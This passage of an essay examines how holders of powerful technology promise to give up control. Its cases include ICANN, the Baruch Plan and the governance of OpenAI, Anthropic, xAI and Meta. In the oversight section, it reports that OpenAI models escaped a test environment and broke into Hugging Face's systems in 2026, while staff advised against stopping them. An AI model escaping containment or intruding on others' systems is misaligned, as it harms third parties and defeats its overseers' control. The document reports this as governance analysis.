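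He also gave up less than a typical founder. Anyone can copy Python's code and start a rival version, so he had always needed the developers' consent. The role brought him prestige and a heavy workload but no profits, and a nonprofit foundation already held the trademarks. By 2018, S in the earlier inequality was low for him, and he lost little by leaving. His case shows that a holder can give up control without designing what comes next if a capable group already exists to receive it.

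### The internet's naming system

In 1998, the United States government promised to give up its oversight of the system that lets people reach websites by name. The system relies on the root zone, a master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. Whoever controls this list could in principle remove a country's domain from it. The government had paid for much of the internet's early development, and contractors maintained the list on its behalf.

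In June 1998, the Commerce Department said in a policy statement that a new private nonprofit should take over the management of internet names and addresses. The department hoped to finish the handover before 2000 and set September 30, 2000, as the latest date, provided the new body was established and stable. A few months later, engineers, businesses and others formed the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) in California, and it began the work under agreements with the department.

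The date passed, and the department repeatedly extended the agreements. In 2005, it openly reversed its 1998 promise by announcing that it would keep its role in approving changes to the root zone, with no end date. The same year, after American conservative groups complained, it asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a domain for pornography. This showed other governments that the department's oversight could matter.

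Pressure on the United States to give up control grew in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance online. ICANN's leaders and other technical organizations called for its work to be internationalized faster, and some governments wanted a United Nations body to take over. In March 2014, the Commerce Department said it would complete the transfer if the internet community wrote an acceptable plan. The plan had to keep the system secure, stable and open, meet the needs of the organizations that relied on it, and have broad support. The department also ruled out any plan that put governments in charge.

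Engineers, companies, civil society groups and government representatives then spent two years writing the plan, while the department kept its contract. Their plan gave ICANN's user communities new powers to dismiss its board, reject its budget and block changes to its most important bylaws. ICANN adopted these rules before the contract ended, so it never had a period without outside oversight.

Opponents in Congress had blocked spending on the transfer for two years, but they failed to renew the ban in September 2016. Four states asked a federal court to stop the transfer, and a judge refused on September 30. The contract expired that night, 16 years after the original deadline.

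The United States could have kept its role, but it transferred real authority to ICANN, a body that no single government controls. The transfer would be hard to reverse. However, ICANN is still a California corporation, so American courts and Congress have more power over it than any foreign government does.

### The Baruch Plan for atomic energy

On June 14, 1946, less than a year after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. He presented the plan to a new United Nations commission on behalf of President Truman. The authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of production, beginning with uranium mines, and would inspect and license the rest. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about ten.

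Under the offer, other countries would first accept the authority, its inspectors and automatic punishments for violations. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishments. Once this system worked, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge. The plan gave no date for this last step, and Truman privately told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

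Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and talks deadlocked in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

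Acemoglu's commitment problem arose here between states, because each side's plan required the other to take the greater risk. Under the American plan, Soviet leaders would have to open their territory and give up their own bomb project while the United States was still armed, and they could do little if it then refused to disarm. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

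Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. An earlier American draft, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, did not mention removing the veto, and some of its supporters thought Baruch's additions made rejection certain. But Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb program and was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors under any version of the plan. The United States also weakened its case by testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

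The table compares the two American promises.

| | Internet naming | Atomic energy |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States would give up | Approval of changes to a technical list | Its bombs and control of its own production |
| Recipient | A nonprofit that had done the work since 1998 | An authority that did not yet exist |
| Whose consent it needed | Mainly its own government's | That of its main rival |
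| Deadline | September 2000 | None |
| What happened if nobody acted at the end | Its control expired | Its control continued |

The difference in value between the root zone and the bomb probably matters most. Giving up its only atomic bombs could make a government lose a war, while giving up the root zone only reduces its influence. The recipient's record also mattered. The United States could watch ICANN run the system for 18 years before giving up control. Nobody could test the atomic authority in the same way unless the Soviet Union joined it first.

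Whether the Baruch Plan belongs in a count of broken promises is debatable. The United States offered to give up control on certain conditions, which other countries did not meet. But the United States had chosen those conditions itself, and leaving out every such offer would make promised transfers look more reliable than they are. The internet promise of 1998 was also conditional. The Commerce Department decided for itself whether ICANN was stable enough, which let the department miss its own deadline by 16 years.

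## OpenAI's promises to share control of AGI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has promised since its early years to share control of AGI. Its early promises were broad, but almost nobody outside the company could enforce them. Two state governments can enforce its current commitments, which offer the public much less.

In June 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, suggested to Elon Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what this meant in unclear cases, and Altman proposed himself, Musk and three other technology billionaires. By November, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published, he was planning a nonprofit in which he, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders.

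OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit that December. This limited them, because a nonprofit has no owners who can take its profits, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court if its directors misuse its assets. But the founders still chose the board, so they had accepted restrictions on how they could use their control without sharing it.

Altman went further in October 2016, when he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governing board. He said that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. But he gave no date for creating the board, and nobody could sue to make him create it. OpenAI has never held such an election. The closest it came was in 2023, when it gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help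 set rules for AI, but the results did not bind the company.

### Musk's request for temporary control

By 2017, the founders had decided that building AGI would cost billions of dollars, more than they could expect from donations. They agreed with Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, that they needed a for-profit company. They then spent six weeks negotiating over who would control it.

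Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. In September 2017, his liaison to OpenAI, Shivon Zilis, described him as fairly firm on owning 50–60%. Altman later testified that Musk had initially wanted 90%, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*.

Musk also set out a plan for the board, under which he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He would appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Sutskever and their co-founder Greg Brockman. New investors and independent directors would then join until the board had 12 seats, or more likely 16. Musk's share of the votes would fall from 57% to 25%, the minimum he said he was comfortable with. He said that if everyone else on the board opposed the founders, the founders "should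 probably lose".

Under this plan, Musk would have lost his majority as soon as an eighth director joined. But the same email said a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked every new director and preserved his majority indefinitely. The plan also set no deadline for expanding the board.

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On September 20, they wrote to Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want this, but they worried that as the company made real progress, he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary." A founder's promise to give up control becomes harder to keep as control becomes more valuable. In the same email, they told Altman they did not understand why being chief executive mattered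 so much to him.

Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018.

Altman and Musk gave their accounts of the negotiation in court in 2026, after Musk sued OpenAI. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman also doubted that Musk would step back, because in Altman's experience with startups, leaders rarely gave up power over a successful company, as Wang reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). This fits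 how rarely founders of listed companies give up their extra votes.

Musk testified that his majority would have shrunk as OpenAI grew and took on more shareholders. He pointed to Tesla, where he said his stake had fallen from a majority to about 15% (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, 2026). OpenAI replied that Musk had offered no assurance that he would give up his majority on the board.

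Musk did let his ownership of Tesla shrink a great deal. But he remained its chief executive and later sought more control there, and he still controls SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, xAI. Altman was a defendant with a strong interest in making Musk's promise look empty. The 2017 emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit. They confirm that Musk promised to reduce his control and that two co-founders doubted he would. They do not mention his refusal to sign a contract, so that claim depends on testimony.

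If Altman's account is right, Musk's refusal is evidence about his intentions. A sunset clause could have ended his majority on a fixed date, and someone who expected to lose it quickly would have given up little by agreeing. Musk may still have had an honest reason to refuse. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI recalls him saying that he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it before. A founder with that fear might sincerely plan to share power but want to decide for himself when it was safe.

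### The charter and the capped-profit company

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter promising to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Critics call this the stop-and-assist commitment.

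To keep the stop-and-assist commitment, OpenAI would have to give up a great deal of power, though to a rival developer rather than to the public. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to qualify. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has not stopped competing with anyone under this clause.

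In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. OpenAI later promised that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and it excluded them from the rights it gave Microsoft, its largest investor. This promise would take effect only when OpenAI's own board decided that the company had built AGI.

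In a 2023 statement about its plans for AGI, OpenAI wrote that it wanted the technology's benefits, access and governance "to be widely and fairly shared." It hoped that "the institutions of the world" would eventually agree on broad limits to how people could use AI, and it called for public consultation on major decisions. It pointed to its nonprofit as a safeguard in the meantime, because the nonprofit could override investors' interests and cancel what the company owed them.

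OpenAI's 2023 statement described hopes more than obligations. It did not name an institution that would receive any power or give a date for the transfer. Its most specific claim was that the nonprofit board could already overrule the business, and the board tested that power later that year.

### The board that fired Altman

In June 2023, Altman said in a public interview that nobody should trust one person with this technology. He said he had no super-voting shares and that the board could fire him, which he thought was important. He also said the board should eventually become democratic and represent all of humanity.

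The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Board member Helen Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever, another board member, had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said there had been misunderstandings.

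Altman was chief executive again five days later. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter supporting his return and threatening to leave, and Microsoft had prepared to hire him and anyone who followed him. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the letter too. He said he did this to save the company from destruction. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman lost their seats, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

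Altman was legally correct in June that the board could fire him, and it did, but it could not keep him out. By Gardiner Means's test, the people in control in November 2023 were Altman's supporters among the staff and investors, whose pressure changed the board. It is less clear whether Altman himself was in control. The employees might not have backed him if the board had explained its decision better, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding his return. In a March 2024 interview, Altman accepted that the board's legal power to fire him had not worked in practice and called this a failure of governance.

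Altman had no special votes but kept his job as chief executive because investors and staff supported him, whereas some founders lost that job despite their super-voting shares. A promise that a board can dismiss a leader is therefore worth most when the organization could survive without that leader.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business and leave the nonprofit with a minority stake (ProMarket, 2025). The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education.

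OpenAI dropped part of this plan in May 2025, after criticism and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It still planned to adopt the new type of company and remove the cap on profits, which Fortune (2025) reports would make it easier to raise capital. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, and it took effect on October 28, 2025.

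The table draws on a comparison in the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can block safety and security decisions |
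| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but outside the company's founding document |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Tufts University professor Ebrahim (2026) explains that on other decisions, the board chooses how to weigh the public interest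 against profit.

The attorneys general also required a majority of independent directors and an annual public report on the company's progress toward its mission. Senior executives must be available to meet with their offices at least quarterly, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice before any deal that reduces the nonprofit's rights. The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks these terms, whereas no one had that power over Altman's promise of an elected board. In exchange, OpenAI no longer has to let the nonprofit govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI.

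Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote, this would be difficult without the Foundation's 26%, because about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. The Foundation would still choose the replacement. Its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of stock, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and keep that power, as Aguilar and Bracy note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). But selling them would make it easier for other shareholders to remove the directors it had chosen.

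On the day of the restructuring, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". This is true if control means choosing who makes the main decisions. But the two boards have almost the same members, including Altman. When the restructuring took effect, the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit can formally overrule the company, but nearly everyone who would have to do so also helps run the company.

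The OpenAI Foundation's directors can replace the company's whole board but are barely separate from it. The independent board at Ben & Jerry's had nearly the opposite problem, since it was separate from the owner but could not choose the chief executive. Neither arrangement gives an outside group both the independence and the power to overrule the people in charge.

### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's defense

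Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of breaking their promise to run OpenAI as a charity. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. By the time of the trial, Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, and order up to $150 billion in payments to the nonprofit, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026).

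On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors ruled only on timing and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that the appeal would be hard to win because whether he had met the deadline was a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026).

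In its defense, OpenAI argues that it never promised to stay a nonprofit forever and could not have raised enough money as one. Sutskever, who had left the company by then, also testified that there had been no such promise, though he estimated his own stake at about $7 billion. OpenAI's notes of a September 2017 call show Musk discussing how to "transition from non-profit" to some kind of company with a philanthropic purpose. OpenAI also argues that its founders protected the mission by refusing to let Musk control AGI. Altman told the court that they had built an "extremely large charity".

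Musk's lawyers responded by citing Brockman's private journal from November 2017. Brockman had written that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt." OpenAI says these lines concerned an offer it never accepted, under which Brockman and Sutskever would have committed to the nonprofit in return for Musk's support. It says the two thought it would be dishonest to accept Musk's terms and then create a for-profit without him. The surrounding entries make this reading plausible, but they also show that Brockman expected Musk to feel deceived.

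OpenAI's defense works better against Musk than against its other critics. Musk had supported a for-profit company, so he is in a weak position to object to OpenAI creating one. But the public had no part in those negotiations. OpenAI told the public that the nonprofit would govern AGI, then gave up that commitment before AGI arrived. OpenAI's need for money may explain that decision, but it does not mean that OpenAI kept its promise.

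The founders rejected Musk's promise because people who intend to share control may change their minds as a company approaches AGI. The same argument applies to the founders, since OpenAI's plans changed as it grew. In 2016, Altman spoke of an elected board, but eight years later the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It did not fully carry out that proposal, largely because two public officials had the power to object.

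### Oversight since the restructuring

The Safety and Security Committee has used some of its power. Kolter, who chairs it, testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company had not resisted. The delays are evidence that the committee does more than approve decisions OpenAI has already made, although the public does not know which models it delayed or for how long.

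The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that in June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee failed to act or had no chance to.

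The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. The committee's members are all part-time directors. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. By the coalition's September report, it had not named one, but it had added two directors who sit on both boards. Both run businesses that are major OpenAI customers.

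California has continued to investigate OpenAI, according to Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to another coalition critical of the restructuring. They also complain that no independent appraiser checked whether the nonprofit received a fair price for the rights it gave up. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026, but its old claim on all profits above the caps might have been worth more if AGI proved extremely profitable.

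The nonprofit can also receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could tempt the committee to favor speed over caution. The Foundation's directors would then face a milder form of the conflict of interest that the restructuring was supposed to remove from safety decisions.

OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to list its shares (Fortune, 2026). Because the filing was confidential, the public could not see how a listing would affect the Foundation's special stock or the committee's rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both would survive. A listing could bring in many shareholders who never agreed to put the mission first, and they would have reason to challenge the Foundation if it blocked a profitable product.

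On the day news of the IPO filing emerged, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay against leaving most AI capability with "a small number of institutions". They called for an international body to coordinate work on the most advanced AI and slow it down if necessary, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*. Depending on its powers, such a body could be a broader institution with a real say over AGI. But OpenAI cannot create it alone, and the essay did not commit the company to hand over anything if governments fail to create it.

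### The November 2026 proposal

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

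Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer might therefore stay within the agreed limit while its systems became much more powerful in other ways.

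The proposal would restrict what developers build but leave the same people in charge of each company, so it does not transfer control of AGI to anyone. The pledge to preserve human control concerns whether people or AI systems are in charge, so a world in which Altman alone directed an obedient AGI would satisfy it. The limits would transfer some control if an outside body could judge the safeguards and stop a developer that disagreed. Otherwise, the developers that agreed to a limit could also agree to raise it.

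## Who controls Anthropic and other AGI developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets an outside trust choose most of its directors. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The trust limits the founders' control, while their voting majority protects that control from investors.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

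Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who could choose and remove some of its directors through a special class of stock, Class T, that earns no profits. The number of directors they could choose would rise as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years.

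The Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Its other two directors are Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whose appointment in April 2026 gave the Trust's directors a majority.

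That majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May. The pseudonymous blogger loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the seat was still empty in early October. The board then had three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties on most questions. The founders had not taken anything away, since the Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat. But the Trust was making little use of its power by leaving such an important seat empty for more than four months.

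Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. The trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, and its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. This gives a founder time to object, though not the power to veto.

In November 2026, one of the Trust's five positions was vacant. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization and chairs the Trust, was the only original trustee left. The trustees had chosen the other three: Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. With each replacement, the Trust becomes less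 of a group that the company picked. Anthropic (2026) emphasizes that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its managers and investors.

### Who can change the Trust's powers

The founders cannot abolish the Trust by outvoting it. Under the charter that loops examined, turning Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other share classes.

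However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, because the Trust was an experiment. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement containing the rules when loops wrote, so outsiders could not check how large the majority had to be.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October 2026 listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive their own class of stock, Class E, which carries a vote only on certain matters.

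Employees could be the founders' strongest allies rather than a check on them. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023, but they helped Sam Altman return by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, employees who supported Anthropic's founders as strongly could help them defeat the Trust lawfully.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the stock passed to someone who did not share Anthropic's mission. Those provisions require directors to balance several interests and leave them a lot of discretion, so it would still matter who chose the directors.

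### The founders' share

The founders' extra votes come from a single Class F share owned by a holding company called Founder LLC. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The share earns no profits, and issuing more stock does not dilute it.

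Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, or about 1.4% each. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion.

Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. If all of them did, they would own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote. They would give up a great deal of wealth but no control, much as the Chouinard family gave up the profits of Patagonia but kept the power to run it.

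A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share so, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of them can direct it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. This stops Dario Amodei from using the share alone but does little to restrain founders who agree with each other.

The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. This sunset clause depends on an event rather than a date, and the founders can delay it by staying. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, it would take about 22 years on average for five of them to leave. Control could become more concentrated before then, because two founders would be a majority if only three remained.

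Ordinary shareholders would then decide the general votes, while the Trust would keep its right, which has no expiry date, to elect most of the board. KSL reports that the board would also be split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which would slow down an investor who bought most of the voting shares.

### Which decisions each body controls

The 50.1% and the Trust's board majority are powers over different decisions, so adding them makes no sense. The table combines the listing documents with Delaware's default rules for charter amendments and mergers.

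| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing four of the seven directors | The Trust, although one seat needs an additional approval |
| Electing the other three directors | The founders |
| Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the board |
| Changing the charter or merging the company | The board proposes, and the founders can approve or block |
| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees |
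| Setting strategy and running the company | Executives, under the board's supervision |

The Trust's most important power is the indirect one it has over the chief executive, through the directors it elects. But if the founders' three directors supported Amodei, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote against him. One of those four seats requires additional approval, without which the Trust could fill only three. The Trust's directors also owe their duties to the company and do not have to follow the trustees' wishes.

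The trustees have little direct say over the technology. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the listing documents, they have no authority over daily management and strategy. However, loops found that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust could then ask its directors to stop the transfer.

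Investors also lost power in the listing. Before it, preferred shareholders, who are mostly investors, elected one director and common shareholders elected two. The founders' share now decides all three seats. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the new structure, so they may have wanted the founders to have control, or at least accepted it to get a listing.

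Anthropic's handover to the Trust gets mixed results on the four tests. The founders probably could have kept the power they gave away, since no law required them to create the Trust. The Trust has real legal authority, but no public dispute has tested whether it could use that authority against the founders. Its trustees choose their own successors, as a broader institution needs to, but the founders may be able to overrule them with help from employees, so the handover may be reversible.

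The founders have not yet given up any control through the Class F share. It is a promise that their control will end after most of them have left, so a founder who wants to stay gives up very little.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, perhaps soon, and recognized that little yet limited the companies developing it. They said the Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, could restrain the company when caution and profit conflicted.

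Anthropic defends the founders' share on similar grounds. According to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the company describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the founders' decisions may hurt the share price. The seven left OpenAI together in 2020, and some have known each other for more than a decade. This shared history makes it less likely that one of them will seize control from the rest, but also that they will check each other.

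If the founders' share is meant to protect the mission from investors, its sunset clause is odd. The general votes will eventually pass to ordinary shareholders, the group Anthropic wanted to protect itself from. The Trust would then have to restrain them without the founders' help. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company at that point. He is right about the board but leaves out the shareholders' power to block charter changes and mergers.

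Wise objects to the arrangement because public investors cannot outvote the founders and so must trust their judgment. This is a fair description, but investors knew it before they bought shares. People who do not own shares have a stronger complaint, since Anthropic's AI could affect them and they have no vote.

Others object to the Trust's secrecy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the Trust opaque because it could fill most of the board and block important decisions under undisclosed rules. The listing documents explained more about how the Trust works when they appeared four days later. Nobody can judge how secure the Trust is without knowing exactly who can dissolve it.

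Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust will do what its creators intended. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees made their names in health, national security, economics and physics, which supports his view. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024. But trustees can seek expert advice, and they may most need good judgment in choosing directors and the willingness to remove them.

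Fried and Reiter blame the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's for harming its owner, so they would worry more about a Trust that is too strong. Anthropic has tried to avoid that problem by letting large majorities change the Trust. But making it easier to correct bad trustees may also make it easier to remove good ones.

Suppliers could also gain influence without votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, both through shares with no general vote. Both also supply computing power, and Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. Zinner notes that some suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay rent, but finds no evidence that they have used these rights to pressure it. The share sale raised about $117 billion, more than the $70.7 billion due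 in the year after September 2026, so this pressure is more likely to come later.

### SpaceX and Meta

Elon Musk's control of xAI is much simpler. SpaceX has owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, since February 2026. Musk has a claim on about 42% of SpaceX's cash flows and more than 80% of its votes, so he could win even a vote that required a two-thirds majority. Anthropic's founders have a much smaller majority, which they can use only if at least four of them agree, and even then they cannot choose most of the board.

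xAI once had a weak version of Anthropic's commitment to the public. Musk set it up in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. The status would not have transferred any control, because Musk would still have chosen the directors who balanced profit against the public interest. Dropping it removed even the duty to do so.

Musk has argued that he needs more control of Tesla, which has one vote per share, because of what the company is building. In January 2024, he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. He said this would give him influence but still let other shareholders overturn his decisions. He later said he worried about being ousted after building a robot army. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could bring him to roughly 25% if the company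 meets very ambitious targets.

Musk's position at SpaceX is hard to reconcile with that standard. He has more than three times the share of votes he said he needed at Tesla, and other shareholders cannot outvote him. His fear of being removed may be sincere at both companies. But if building powerful technology is a reason to keep control, that reason will grow stronger as the technology improves and will be strongest when AGI arrives.

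Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta closely resembles the hypothetical founder's. In 2025, he owned about 13% of Meta and had about 61% of the votes through shares with ten votes each. These shares have no expiry date, and he could keep them if he resigned as chief executive.

In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg offered to accept a limit on his control of Facebook, now Meta. The company proposed to create shares with no votes, which would have let him give away most of his stock without losing control. In return, he would have lost his extra votes if he left the company's leadership. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. The shareholders blocked one way for him to strengthen his control, but they also lost a protection against his keeping it after he left.

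Zuckerberg has given Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that began work in 2020, the power to overrule the company on whether a particular post stays online. The board's recommendations on general policy are advisory, and it has no authority over how Meta develops AI. Giving away small decisions may help a controller keep the large ones, because he can point to the outside body as evidence of restraint.

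Reuters points to Meta as a warning. For years the company pushed back against shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Shareholders who could not outvote Zuckerberg had to rely on courts and regulators. With AGI, a penalty years after the decision may come too late to undo the harm.

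### DeepMind's attempt at independence

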